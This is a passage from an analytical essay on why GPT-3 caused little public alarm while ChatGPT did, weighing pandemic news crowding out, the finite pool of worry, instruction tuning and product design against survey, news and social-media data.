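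Later results clearly favoured those who expected rapid progress over those who thought GPT-3 was near the limit of its method, but gave less support to the idea that size alone would be enough. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) described a model that outperformed GPT-3 with fewer than half as many parameters, but had learned from more than four times as much text. Instruction tuning (further training that makes a model follow requests) and training on reasoning also made a large difference. These results show that the people most alarmed by GPT-3 had judged its technical significance better than most of those who dismissed it, though the results do not settle whether AI will cause human extinction.

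Their audience was small. Stewart found that worldwide searches for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, roughly quadrupled in the two years to early 2023, but were still only about as common as searches for the colonization of the moon.

### Why attention may not have turned into fear

These arguments may help explain why people who did hear about GPT-3 rarely became afraid of AI itself. This is an inference, since none of the polls asked respondents which arguments they had come across.

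The misuse researchers feared what extremists and propagandists would do with a text generator. They wanted to control who could use it, which OpenAI was already doing. Critics of bias and scale blamed companies for careless choices about data, energy and the treatment of their staff, so readers they persuaded had more reason to be angry with Google than to fear a machine. Marcus and Davis warned against trusting GPT-3, but mistakes such as recommending a bathing suit for court made it seem unlikely to take over the world. Only the scaling argument gave people a reason to fear AI itself, and to accept it they had to look past GPT-3's obvious mistakes and think about models that did not yet exist. The argument also appeared mainly in long essays and on specialist forums.

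Most people probably never encountered these arguments, so the arguments alone cannot explain why the polls stayed flat. Critics made many of the same points in 2023, when AI had the public's attention, and concern still rose sharply.

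## Whether pandemic news crowded GPT-3 out

GPT-3 appeared during the biggest news story in decades, so it might have caused little alarm because people were busy with the pandemic. Crowding out is the loss of attention to one subject because another takes up news space or people's time. The argument that this happened to GPT-3 makes four claims. First, news organisations have limited space and staff, and their readers have limited time. Second, COVID-19 took up an exceptional share of all three. Third, journalists therefore wrote less about AI, and people read and talked about it less. Fourth, fewer people became worried about AI because they paid less attention to it.

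*How COVID-19 Displaced Climate Change* (Rauchfleisch et al., 2021) traces the idea that issues compete for attention to a 1992 "zero-sum theory", which holds that one issue can gain attention only at the expense of others. Media researchers call an issue that suddenly takes over the news a "killer issue" and those that lose coverage "victim issues". People come to see a victim issue as less urgent even if nobody has solved it.

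News output and public attention are not quite fixed. Media Cloud's *2020*, an analysis of more than 27 million stories from over 10,000 American news sources, found that monthly output rose from September 2020, apparently because of the election. Lockdowns also gave some people more time to spend online and on ventures such as Project December, so the pandemic may have brought GPT-3 some attention as well as taking some away.

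### How much of the news was about COVID-19

Krawczyk and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Online News Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, collected 26 million articles from the archived front pages of 172 news sites in 11 countries, going back to 2015. About 4.5 million of the articles appeared between January and mid-October 2020, and 25.3% of those featured COVID-19. The share was highest between March and May and stayed above 20% later in the year. On American sites, about 26% of front-page articles featured COVID-19 and about 15% featured Donald Trump, who was running for re-election.

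The Economist's *The Biggest Story Ever?* (2020) gives much higher figures. The magazine found "covid-19" or "coronavirus" in 47% of its own articles that year, and in four fifths of them in late March. The figure for The New York Times was 46% for the year. The magazine searched both archives back to the mid-19th century, and only the world wars came close. The word "war" appeared in 54% of The Economist's articles in 1941 and 39% of The New York Times's in 1918.

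The two measures differ mainly in what they count as a COVID-19 story. Krawczyk and colleagues searched only an article's headline and short description for a few keywords, such as "pandemic" and "lockdown". They would have missed a report on overcrowded hospitals if neither contained a keyword, and they acknowledge that their method underestimates the total. The Economist counted an article if either of its terms appeared anywhere in the text, so a profile of a carmaker would count if it mentioned that coronavirus had closed its factory. The Economist also looked at only two publications. Media Cloud's figure for the whole year falls between the two, with 37% of American stories referring to the pandemic, but the share was nearly 75% during the spring peak.

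The narrower count is a better guide to crowding out, because an article about AI that mentions the virus in passing still covers AI. The Economist's percentages show how many other subjects the pandemic had affected, not how many it had displaced from the news.

### The protests and the election

OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper on 28 May, when COVID-19's share of the news was falling from its peak and protests over George Floyd's murder were spreading across the United States. According to Media Cloud, 36% of American news stories on 31 May mentioned Floyd. The GDELT Project's *TV News Rapidly Ramps Back Up Covid-19 Coverage* reported that television news had largely abandoned the virus for the protests before returning to it.

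In American newspapers that week, GPT-3 would therefore have competed for space more with the protests than with the pandemic. But a technical paper about a model that few people could try was unlikely to make general news in any week. The GPT-3 demonstrations in July and the Guardian article on 8 September are better tests of whether the pandemic crowded it out, since they gave newspapers something entertaining to print. COVID-19 still featured in more than a fifth of front-page articles in those months. The presidential election was also approaching, and it came up in 10% of American stories over the year and in a third of stories on election day and the day after.

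Without the pandemic, coverage of the protests and the election would probably have filled much of the space that went to COVID-19. The protests drew attention to one AI story, IBM's exit from facial recognition, but GPT-3 had no obvious connection to the protests, the election or the virus.

### What happened to news about AI

No study appears to have tested whether the pandemic reduced coverage of GPT-3. The closest evidence concerns AI in general. University of Toronto researchers counted articles on AI and data science in Factiva, a newspaper database. Coverage in English-language papers grew rapidly until 2018, slowed in 2019 and fell during the pandemic. Monthly figures for Canadian papers from January 2020 to May 2021 show a rebound.

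Crowding out could produce such a fall and recovery. However, growth in AI coverage had already slowed before COVID-19, perhaps because a cycle of hype had peaked in 2018, as a study cited by Ryazanov and colleagues proposed. The Toronto researchers, who used newspaper articles as a sign of how quickly businesses were adopting AI, thought coverage fell during the pandemic because journalists had fewer innovations and investments to report. If so, the pandemic reduced the supply of AI news but not the space for it, and would not have limited coverage of GPT-3.

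Even the fall is uncertain, because another count showed a rise. Media use of the term "AI" grew steadily from 2016 through most of 2022, according to an analysis by the company Everypixel that was reported by MarketingProfs, a site for marketing professionals. The analysis drew on a growing collection of online newspapers and magazines, so a raw count would rise even if AI's share of the news did not. This is weaker evidence than the Toronto count, but the two together do not establish that AI news slumped during the pandemic.

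The pandemic changed what some AI stories were about. Duberry and Hamidi (2021), in *Contrasted media frames of AI during the COVID-19 pandemic*, searched The New York Times, The Guardian, Le Monde, Le Temps and Politico Europe for articles mentioning AI during a 30-day period when the virus was at its peak in Europe but had not yet hit the United States hard. Of the 54 articles they found, 35 also mentioned COVID-19. The European papers wrote about AI mainly as a possible tool against the pandemic, with a balance of risks and benefits. The New York Times was more optimistic than pessimistic.

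People reading about AI that month would often have seen it described as a possible help in an emergency. That might have made AI seem less threatening, and it gave technology reporters a more pressing subject than a text-generating program. But the sample is small, with 54 articles from five outlets, and it predates GPT-3's release. An article can also mention both AI and COVID-19 without being about medicine. The AI Index's list of the biggest AI ethics stories of 2020 has no pandemic story in its top five. Medical and other pandemic uses may have dominated AI news for a few weeks in spring, but there is little sign that they still did when the GPT-3 demonstrations spread in July.

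### Climate change as a test case

Researchers have measured the pandemic's effect on attention to climate change much more thoroughly than its effect on attention to AI. Both are long-term dangers with no direct connection to the virus, and climate change was prominent enough in 2019 to leave plenty of data.

In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) used a record of every link that Facebook users in the United States shared between August 2019 and December 2020. They counted links whose title or short description contained "climate change" or "global warming", in any of 21 languages. Until 23 March 2020, these made up 0.25% of all shared links on a typical day. From 24 March to 8 August, their share was 80% lower, at 0.05%. The absolute number of climate links also fell, so their share did not drop merely because people shared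 more of everything else. The sharing of climate links recovered briefly in the autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, and then dropped again.

The period of low coverage included both the release of the GPT-3 paper and the July demonstrations. If AI coverage fell as much as climate change coverage did, GPT-3 debuted at a very bad time to get news attention.

Other measures show smaller falls. Rauchfleisch and colleagues examined more than a million articles from 34 Swiss news outlets and tweets from nearly 300,000 Swiss Twitter users. They used data up to the end of January 2020 to estimate how attention to climate change would have developed without COVID-19. The outlets published 46% fewer climate articles than estimated, or about 60 fewer a day, and users posted 55% fewer climate tweets. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen,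 Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of tweets with a British location that contained the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%, a drop of 56%.

Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, found that people posted fewer tweets about climate change on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths. Their sample contained nearly 19 million such tweets from 2019 to 2021, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022). The yearly totals also fell, even though more people used Twitter each day in 2020 and 2021 and there were more hurricanes and larger wildfires to discuss. The daily pattern is better evidence of crowding out than a single drop in March 2020, which could have had many causes.

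Subjects other than climate change also lost coverage. Coverage of Russia on American television fell to its lowest level since 2012, according to The GDELT Project's *Russia Finally Fades From The News After Eight Years*. Rauchfleisch and colleagues found a similar loss for Brexit and expected the same of many other issues. AI probably lost some coverage too.

Climate coverage had more room to fall than AI coverage, though, because the months before the pandemic were unusually busy for the climate movement. Swiss coverage rose with a United Nations summit and a large demonstration in September 2019, another climate conference in December, and Greta Thunberg's visit and the Australian bushfires in January. Lockdowns then made it hard to hold marches, which had been a large part of climate news. In the British data, climate's share of tweets fell by more than half, while tweets containing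 "covid" made up only about 1.5% of the total, so a shortage of space was probably not the only cause. Many people will have discussed the pandemic without using that word, but probably not enough to account for the whole drop. Cancelled marches would not have affected GPT-3, whose enthusiasts were posting videos from their own computers.

### Whether people had less worry to spare

People can pay less attention to a danger without becoming less concerned about it. To explain changes in environmental concern, the psychologist Elke Weber proposed the finite pool of worry, the hypothesis that people who worry more about one threat worry less about others. In Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, she attributed a drop in concern about climate change in 2001 to the September 11 attacks, and another in 2008 to the economic collapse. The finite pool of attention is the hypothesis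 that people who pay more attention to one threat pay less attention to others, whether or not their worry changes.

Fewer people would have read about GPT-3 if their attention was limited. If their capacity for worry was limited, even those who read the Guardian's article would have found it harder to fear the model, because they were already afraid of the virus.

Evensen and colleagues tested the worry hypothesis by asking the same 1,858 British people the same questions in April 2019 and in the second half of June 2020, after about three months of lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. When asked which was the bigger danger to the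 world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

The same people responded both times, so a change in respondents cannot explain the result. But the questions were mostly about beliefs, and people can still believe that climate change is serious while thinking and worrying about it less. Evensen and colleagues suggested measuring emotions more directly in future.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020) studied both worry and attention in a conference poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, using about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles from December 2019 to August 2020. When COVID-19 received more attention, climate change and terrorism received less, while unemployment and the economy received more. When case numbers were higher, people paid less attention to climate change and terrorism but worried more about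 them. Individuals also tended to worry more about climate change as their own worry about COVID-19 grew.

The full study, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), covered the United States, Italy and China. It again found that as worry about COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about climate change did not fall. Some people saw the two threats as related, but this explained only part of the pattern. Weber was one of the researchers, and their data gave her hypothesis limited support.

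Smirnov and Hsieh reached the opposite conclusion. On days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, tweets about climate change were fewer and contained less language associated with fear and anger. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) repeated the analysis with nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. It scored emotion with three word lists and accounted for news coverage, natural disasters and political events such as the 2020 election. Fear and anxiety still declined when COVID-19 surged. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

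These results can be compatible with the surveys. If frightened people stopped tweeting about climate change for a while and scientists or companies carried on, the average tweet would become calmer even if nobody felt calmer. Repeated surveys of the same people avoid this problem, so they are better evidence about worry, though tweets better show what people chose to discuss. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed and cites a finding that climate worry declines during armed conflicts.

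The evidence for a limit on attention is therefore stronger than the evidence for a limit on worry. This makes it less likely that readers laughed at the Guardian's robot because the virus had used up their capacity for worry. If anything, Sisco and colleagues' results suggest that anxious people in 2020 might have been quicker to worry about other things. There is no sign that this happened with AI, since Lloyd's Register Foundation found that slightly fewer people expected harm from it in 2021 than in 2019.

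Climate change is an imperfect guide here because people had been worrying about it for years. Evensen and colleagues suggested that it had become a "permanent member" of the pool of worry for many British people. Such a worry can survive a few months of reduced attention. Only a small circle of people had an opinion about GPT-3 when it came out, so the public had no established worry about it, and anyone who missed the news could not start worrying. A loss of attention could therefore have reduced concern about GPT-3 even though it left concern about climate change intact.

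Psychological experiments give this some support. Leaf Van Boven, a psychologist at CU Boulder, and his team found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even for a moment, made it seem more frightening and more worth addressing (CU Boulder, 2020). But the effect of a brief prompt in an experiment may not last. Evensen and colleagues found no significant relationship between whether respondents had heard about climate protests, wildfires, floods and melting glaciers during the previous year and any change in how serious they thought climate change was. More coverage of GPT-3 would have given more people the chance to become worried, but many might still not have worried.

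### Interest in existential risk

The pandemic could also have drawn attention to existential risk. A disaster that experts had warned about for years might have made people more willing to listen to warnings about others, including AI. *The Precipice*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published at the start of March 2020, provides a small test. Ord estimated a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He put the risk from AI at one in ten, higher than for any other single cause, and the risk from engineered pandemics at one in thirty.

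Journalists immediately connected Ord's book with the virus. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) reported his one-in-six estimate on 25 March and argued that the failure to prepare for COVID-19 was a bad sign for greater dangers. *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (Lofthouse, 2020), an article for Oxford's alumni, mentioned that the Guardian had printed an extract from the book's section on pandemics. Lofthouse interviewed Ord in a café that closed a week later, and asked whether there could have been a better time to publish.

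Reviewers were less sure. In *How to avoid extinction*, Raines (2020) thought that lockdown was either a very good or a very bad time to read Ord. The science magazine Undark (2020) found it "somewhat surreal" to read about humanity lasting for millions of years when it was hard to be confident of reaching August. Australian Book Review's *Defending the far future* called it a strange time for a book about risk and said pandemic risk was one of the book's central concerns.

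The pandemic made Ord's work on human extinction more newsworthy than it would normally have been, although it also prevented him from touring to promote the book. But the coverage depended on his discussion of pandemics, which had just become topical. A Guardian reader who saw only the extract would have learned about pandemics but not about AI, the risk he considered greatest. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews called the book timely and listed AI alongside nuclear weapons and biotechnology, but its readers were mostly philosophers.

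At most, the reviews show that editors were willing to publish articles about human extinction in 2020, which makes it harder to argue that the pandemic left no room for the subject. The Guardian published another article on it in September, credited to GPT-3. Reviews do not show how many people read a book or what they thought afterwards.

### How much attention GPT-3 could have lost

If COVID-19 news displaced every other subject in proportion, coverage of AI would have been about a third higher without it. Suppose that 1,000 front-page articles include 253 about COVID-19, as in Krawczyk and colleagues' count, and 10 about AI. Without COVID-19, the other 747 articles would expand to 1,000, and the 10 about AI would become 10 × 1,000 / 747, or about 13.

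AI might have lost more than its proportional share. If a subject has lost a fraction f of its attention, undoing the loss multiplies what is left by 1 / (1 − f), so undoing an 80% fall means multiplying by five. The table applies this to the falls described above and compares the results with the tenfold rise in AI coverage that Ryazanov and colleagues found after ChatGPT.

| Assumption | Loss to undo | 10 AI articles become |
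|---|---|---|
| AI lost its proportional share of front pages (Krawczyk and colleagues) | 25% | 13 |
| AI lost its proportional share of American stories (Media Cloud) | 37% | 16 |
| AI lost as much as climate change in Swiss news (Rauchfleisch and colleagues) | 46% | 19 |
| AI lost as much as climate change in British tweets (Evensen and colleagues) | 56% | 23 |
| AI lost as much as climate change on American Facebook (Spisak and colleagues) | 80% | 50 |
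| AI coverage rose as much as after ChatGPT (Ryazanov and colleagues) | – | 100 |

Even the largest of these losses would account for only half of the later rise. The gap is wider on Twitter, where five times Miyazaki and colleagues' count for GPT-3 would have been about 1,150 tweets a day, less than a tenth of ChatGPT's total.

These figures are only roughly comparable because they count different things, from front-page articles to Facebook links, in different countries. The climate figures show a familiar subject losing attention, whereas GPT-3 was new. Ryazanov and colleagues measured coverage of AI in general, not of one model. They also collected their articles through Google, which may favour recent ones and so could have exaggerated the tenfold rise. The GPT-3 tweets cover nearly three years, including months when the pandemic was less dominant.

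The assumption of proportional expansion could be wrong in either direction. The protests and the election would have filled some of the free space, leaving less for AI. But editors short of space drop their weakest stories first, and in July 2020 a text generator that readers could not try was probably one of the weaker ones.

Attention can also reinforce itself. Spisak and colleagues pointed out that people share fewer articles on a subject when journalists write fewer, and that journalists may write fewer when people stop sharing them. If a few more newspapers had covered the July demonstrations, their readers might have searched for GPT-3 and encouraged other papers to cover it. A modest early loss of coverage could therefore have prevented a much larger wave of interest. This is the strongest argument that crowding out was a major cause, and the calculation cannot rule it out, but none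 of the evidence shows that GPT-3 was close to setting off such a wave.

### AI stories that made the news anyway

The Guardian's article and Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru both attracted wide attention in 2020 despite the pandemic. Reporters could follow Gebru's dispute with Google from day to day. GPT-3 had no similar story to follow, and more space in the news would not have created one.

The pandemic may still have kept out stories less dramatic than Gebru's. The autumn wildfires brought back climate coverage, for example, but routine attention to the subject remained low. Most people saw a better language model as a gradual development, which could not get the coverage that a striking event could.

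The alarm over GPT-2 had faded before the pandemic began. GPT-3 then attracted nearly eight times as many tweets in a shorter period, even though most of 2020 and 2021 fell during the pandemic. If pandemic news had severely crowded out GPT-3, it probably would not have drawn so many more tweets than GPT-2, unless its natural audience was much larger.

The pandemic also held much less of the public's attention by the time ChatGPT appeared. Its effect on climate tweets weakened in 2021 and again in 2022. If the pandemic had been the main reason people took little interest in AI, that interest should have grown as the virus receded. Yet the number of people using AI hashtags on Twitter stayed level until about December 2022. GPT-3 was no longer new by then, and reviving interest in it would have taken a new event, as the wildfires had done for climate change.

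## Whether the missing piece was a public product

GPT-3 may have caused little alarm because most people never used it. According to this explanation, the public needed a text generator that was easy to try, and ChatGPT was the first. If so, an easy-to-use product should draw attention to AI, and that attention should raise concern. These two predictions need separate tests.

### A year without a waitlist

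OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers without a waitlist on 18 November 2021, a year before it launched ChatGPT. If the waitlist had been the main barrier, public interest in AI should have grown during that year.

After OpenAI removed GPT-3's waitlist, AI hashtag use and Google searches for AI stayed level until about December 2022, and concern barely moved between Pew's 2021 and 2022 surveys. There is less evidence about usage. OpenAI put the number of developers at "tens of thousands" when it removed the waitlist, as it had in March 2021. That phrase is vague enough to allow for a large increase, but not for growth into the millions.

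The news hardly reached the general public. AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released*, written for business technology buyers, named Disney, IBM and Salesforce among the companies developing with GPT-3. It also quoted an analyst, Rob Enderle, who said that unchecked AI could wipe out society. Similar warnings made headlines in 2023, but this one appeared in a 2021 trade article.

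The year shows that ending the waitlist was not enough, but it is weak evidence of what a public product would have done. The Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying prompts, required no programming, but it was a developer's tool with a blank text box and a panel of technical settings. It also charged for use once a free credit ran out. Most people had no reason to look for it, and GPT-3 was already eighteen months old when the waitlist ended.

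### What else happened in 2022

Other news could also have drawn attention away from GPT-3 a second time. The World Health Organization named the Omicron variant of the coronavirus eight days after the waitlist ended, and a huge wave of infections followed. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022.

The success of image generators makes this less likely. In April 2022 OpenAI began giving people access to DALL·E 2, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. By September anyone could sign up, and OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reported more than 1.5 million users. OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported more than 3 million by 3 November. OpenAI had found a mass audience for a different model while the same wars and infections filled the news. DALL·E needed no code, and anyone could judge a picture at a glance and post it.

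Two rival image generators, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, also drew more tweets than GPT-3. The totals collected by Miyazaki and colleagues average about 940 tweets a day for Midjourney and 1,060 for Stable Diffusion, compared with 230 for GPT-3, although all three averages include some months after ChatGPT's launch. Yet the number of people using AI hashtags did not rise with them. The news stories were often lighthearted. Ryazanov and colleagues examined 190 sentences from the six months before ChatGPT that described AI in potentially human terms, and more than a fifth came from stories about what AI "thinks" a celebrity would look like at another age.

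Image generators show that an easy-to-use product can attract millions of users without much effect on general interest in AI. Such a product also need not frighten people, since Pew's figure hardly changed in the year image generators became popular.

In June 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told The Washington Post that LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, was sentient. Google rejected the claim and dismissed him the following month. The story received worldwide coverage, but readers could not talk to LaMDA and judge for themselves. Neither the hashtag count nor the search data shows a lasting rise afterwards. GPT-2 had followed the same pattern in 2019, when an alarming claim about a model that outsiders could not try made headlines and then faded.

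### What instruction tuning changed

The models on OpenAI's API had meanwhile become easier to use. In 2020 a user who typed a request might get a list of similar requests instead of an answer. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made such failures less common.

OpenAI's instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 was called InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how they made it with the help of about 40 contractors:

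1. The contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt from best to worst. The researchers used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which response a person would prefer.
3. The first model responded to about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored the results. A training algorithm adjusted the first model's parameters so that it produced higher-scoring responses.

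The second and third steps are called reinforcement learning from human feedback. To test the result, the researchers took prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training and asked contractors to compare the models' responses. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When GPT-3 was given examples in its prompt to help it follow instructions, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

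In tasks such as summarising, where the response should contain only information from the text provided, InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time, compared with 41%). It produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but was not significantly less biased.

Most of the judges had also supplied the training data, so they might have favoured a model that had learned their own tastes. Contractors who had played no part in the training preferred InstructGPT about as often, which makes this less of a problem. But none of them were ordinary members of the public, and the prompts came from people who already used OpenAI's tools.

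OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described training GPT-3 to follow instructions as a process that "unlocks" abilities the model already had. This training used less than 2% as much computation and data as the original training, so OpenAI thought it could teach the model little that was new. If so, some of what amazed people about ChatGPT was already possible with GPT-3 in 2020, but only for someone willing to experiment with prompts.

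Instruction tuning did not create a mass audience by itself. OpenAI put an early InstructGPT model on its API in January 2021 and made InstructGPT the default on 27 January 2022, ten months before it released ChatGPT. Only 8.4% of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted by purpose were for chat, while 45.6% were for writing tasks such as short stories.

### Comparing five products

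A public product may be free, require no programming, take the form of a chat, follow instructions, allow conversation about almost anything, and produce results that are easy to share. The table compares five ways of using a language model before the end of 2022.

| | GPT-3 Playground, 2022 | AI Dungeon with GPT-3 | Project December | BlenderBot 3 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | Free credit, then paid | Paid subscription | $5 for credits | Yes, in the United States | Yes |
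| No programming needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chat format | No, a text box | No, a story told in turns | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instruction tuning | Yes | No | No | Trained mainly for conversation | Yes |
| Open conversation allowed | For private experiments, within content rules | Yes, until filters in April 2021 | Yes, until OpenAI cut it off in 2021 | Yes, with safety filters | Yes, but it refused some requests |
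| Easy sharing | Text with the prompt and output run together | Stories | Transcripts | Screenshots | Screenshots |

People could use all five products without programming, so this alone cannot explain ChatGPT's success. The Playground shows that instruction tuning was not enough without a free chat service. Project December had a chat format and few restrictions, but its model lacked instruction tuning and visitors had to pay to use it.

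The most informative comparison is BlenderBot 3, which Meta, Facebook's parent company, put on a free website in August 2022, less than four months before ChatGPT's release. It could discuss almost anything and search the internet, and its largest version had 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3. Journalists soon got it to insult Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and repeat false claims about the 2020 American election. The public treated it as an embarrassment for Meta and mostly lost interest. A free, open-ended chatbot from a famous company was therefore not enough to cause widespread alarm either.

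Meta had trained BlenderBot 3 mainly to hold a conversation, while ChatGPT could also draft a letter, explain a joke or correct code. Meta's chatbot was available only in the United States, its answers were often worse, and people who distrusted Facebook may have been eager to see it fail. The comparison suggests usefulness mattered, but cannot show how much of the difference came from instruction tuning.

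Nobody had previously offered the public a free chatbot that followed instructions well. The effects of price, chat format and instruction tuning may therefore depend on one another, and comparing these five products cannot separate them. A better test would have given similar groups the same model with one feature changed, such as a free Playground for one group and a free chatbot for another.

The effect of sharing is equally hard to isolate, because people can copy text or take a screenshot of anything. But a chat screenshot is easier to understand because it shows both the question and the answer, whereas many GPT-3 demonstrations in 2020 left out the prompt. Miyazaki and colleagues extracted 93,623 prompts from ChatGPT screenshots on Twitter. Common subjects included rap lyrics, recipes, translations and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines.

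### The launch nobody expected to matter

OpenAI almost did not release ChatGPT. Forbes, as quoted by Willison (2025), reported that the company shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to work on more specialised products. It revived the project in November, after those products failed to win over its own staff and image generators had become popular. "None of us were that enamored by it," said Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. According to Witt in The New York Times, the project manager Nick Turley expected to run ChatGPT as a demonstration for about a month, then use what they learned to build the real product.

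Altman announced ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as "an early demo of what's possible" and warned that it still had many limitations. Some OpenAI employees did not notice the launch. Others had bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an Atlantic report quoted by Willison (2023). ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

Later figures came from several sources and did not all measure the same thing.

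| Figure | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million users | First five days | OpenAI's executives, on Twitter |
| More than 30 million users and about 5 million visits a day | About two months after launch | Two people with knowledge of the figures, speaking to The New York Times |
| More than 100 million users | First two months | Estimate by Similarweb, a web-traffic company |
| 14% of American adults had tried it | By March 2023 | Pew survey |

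The 100 million figure became famous. Teo reported in *ChatGPT just turned one* that analysts at the bank UBS wrote that they could not recall a faster rise. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, Willison trusted the 30 million figure more, because Similarweb estimates traffic partly from data collected by browser extensions. Pew's result equals roughly 36 million people in the United States alone, so the worldwide total by March was probably well above 30 million. Even the lowest estimate is hundreds of times the number of developers OpenAI had reported for its API.

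Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, interviewed four OpenAI staff members for MIT Technology Review. Jan Leike, who led the company's work on making models do what people want, wanted to know why ChatGPT had spread so widely and said, "we don't understand." The same basic models, he said, had been on the API for almost a year. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, said the models scored similarly on standard tests, but ChatGPT was easier to use and better at working out what someone wanted. Users could also correct it and try again. Liam Fedus thought adding conversations to the training data had helped a great deal.

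These explanations support the idea that the product mattered more than any sudden improvement in the model, but they come from people explaining a success they had not predicted, and OpenAI had an interest in presenting ChatGPT as a small step. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, told Heaven that the company had not considered the model a completely new risk because GPT-3.5, the updated GPT-3 it was based on, was already available. Schulman was comparing ChatGPT with its immediate predecessors, but someone who had last tried GPT-3 in 2020 would have noticed a much bigger difference.

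ChatGPT's popularity surprised OpenAI, which had watched developers use GPT-3 for more than two years without seeing any sign that millions of people wanted a chatbot. Other companies had little reason to expect that demand either. Two weeks before ChatGPT's launch, Meta released a free demo of Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, and took it down after three days because it was producing convincing nonsense.

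### How the news coverage changed

News organisations noticed ChatGPT quickly, but their coverage took off later than its use did. Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* found that online coverage picked up strongly only in January and February 2023. Television also began running stories nearly daily in early 2023. By then BuzzFeed had announced that it would use OpenAI's technology for some of its content, Microsoft was adding a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and Google had announced a competitor, Bard.

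People could try ChatGPT as soon as they saw a screenshot and then post one of their own, so it did not need heavy news coverage to find its first million users. GPT-3 had depended much more on journalists and a few testers to show people what it could do. Once ChatGPT had millions of users and some of the world's largest companies were competing over it, journalists had a continuing business story to cover.

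Ryazanov and colleagues summarise the increase in AI coverage as tenfold, but their monthly averages show a smaller rise of about 6.4 times, from 132 articles a month in the six months before ChatGPT's launch to 842 a month in the six months after it. At that ratio, the ten AI articles in the earlier calculation about crowding out would become 64 after ChatGPT instead of 100. If AI had lost as much attention during the pandemic as climate change lost on American Facebook, undoing the loss would raise the count from 10 to 50, about three quarters of the increase. The other assumed losses would each account for less than a quarter.

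But the average of 132 articles comes from June to November 2022, when COVID-19 took up much less of the news than in 2020. The pandemic could have lowered that average only slightly, so its decline cannot explain much of the jump that followed.

The share of articles containing language about danger also rose, from 37.7% to 44.8%. Because total coverage grew too, the number of such articles went from roughly 50 a month before ChatGPT's launch to 380 a month after it. Two researchers read 400 sentences containing such language, half from each period. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two thirds of those from after it. In many of the others, AI was helping to protect people, or the sentence described no clear risk.

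Much of the change came from practical dangers such as fraud, abuse and cheating in exams. Vague references to the "risks" or "dangers" of AI also roughly doubled as a share of the sentences. The share of AI articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence stayed at about 1.9%, but their number rose from 15 to 100 because there were so many more AI articles. Someone who read the news at random was therefore much more likely to come across the subject.

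These figures describe news coverage, not how readers reacted. Miyazaki and colleagues found that tweets about generative AI were mostly positive, especially when people were playing with ChatGPT or using it at work. Illustrators were a clear exception because they objected to companies training image generators on their art without consent. Twitter users posted about AI more often after first mentioning a generative AI tool, but their tone did not change. As with GPT-2 and AI Dungeon, using the tools did not seem to frighten people. However, Twitter users who post about new software are more enthusiastic than average, and the data end in March 2023, before most of that year's prominent warnings.

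### The warnings of 2023

OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Miyazaki and colleagues counted 245,174 tweets about it from the next 13 days, more than GPT-3 had received in almost three years. GPT-4's abilities were only part of the reason for this attention, because paying ChatGPT subscribers could use it and the public was already interested in language models.

Eight days after the release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. AI researchers and technology executives signed it. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" replied that people should focus on the harm AI was already doing. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the method behind modern AI, said he had left Google so he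 could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

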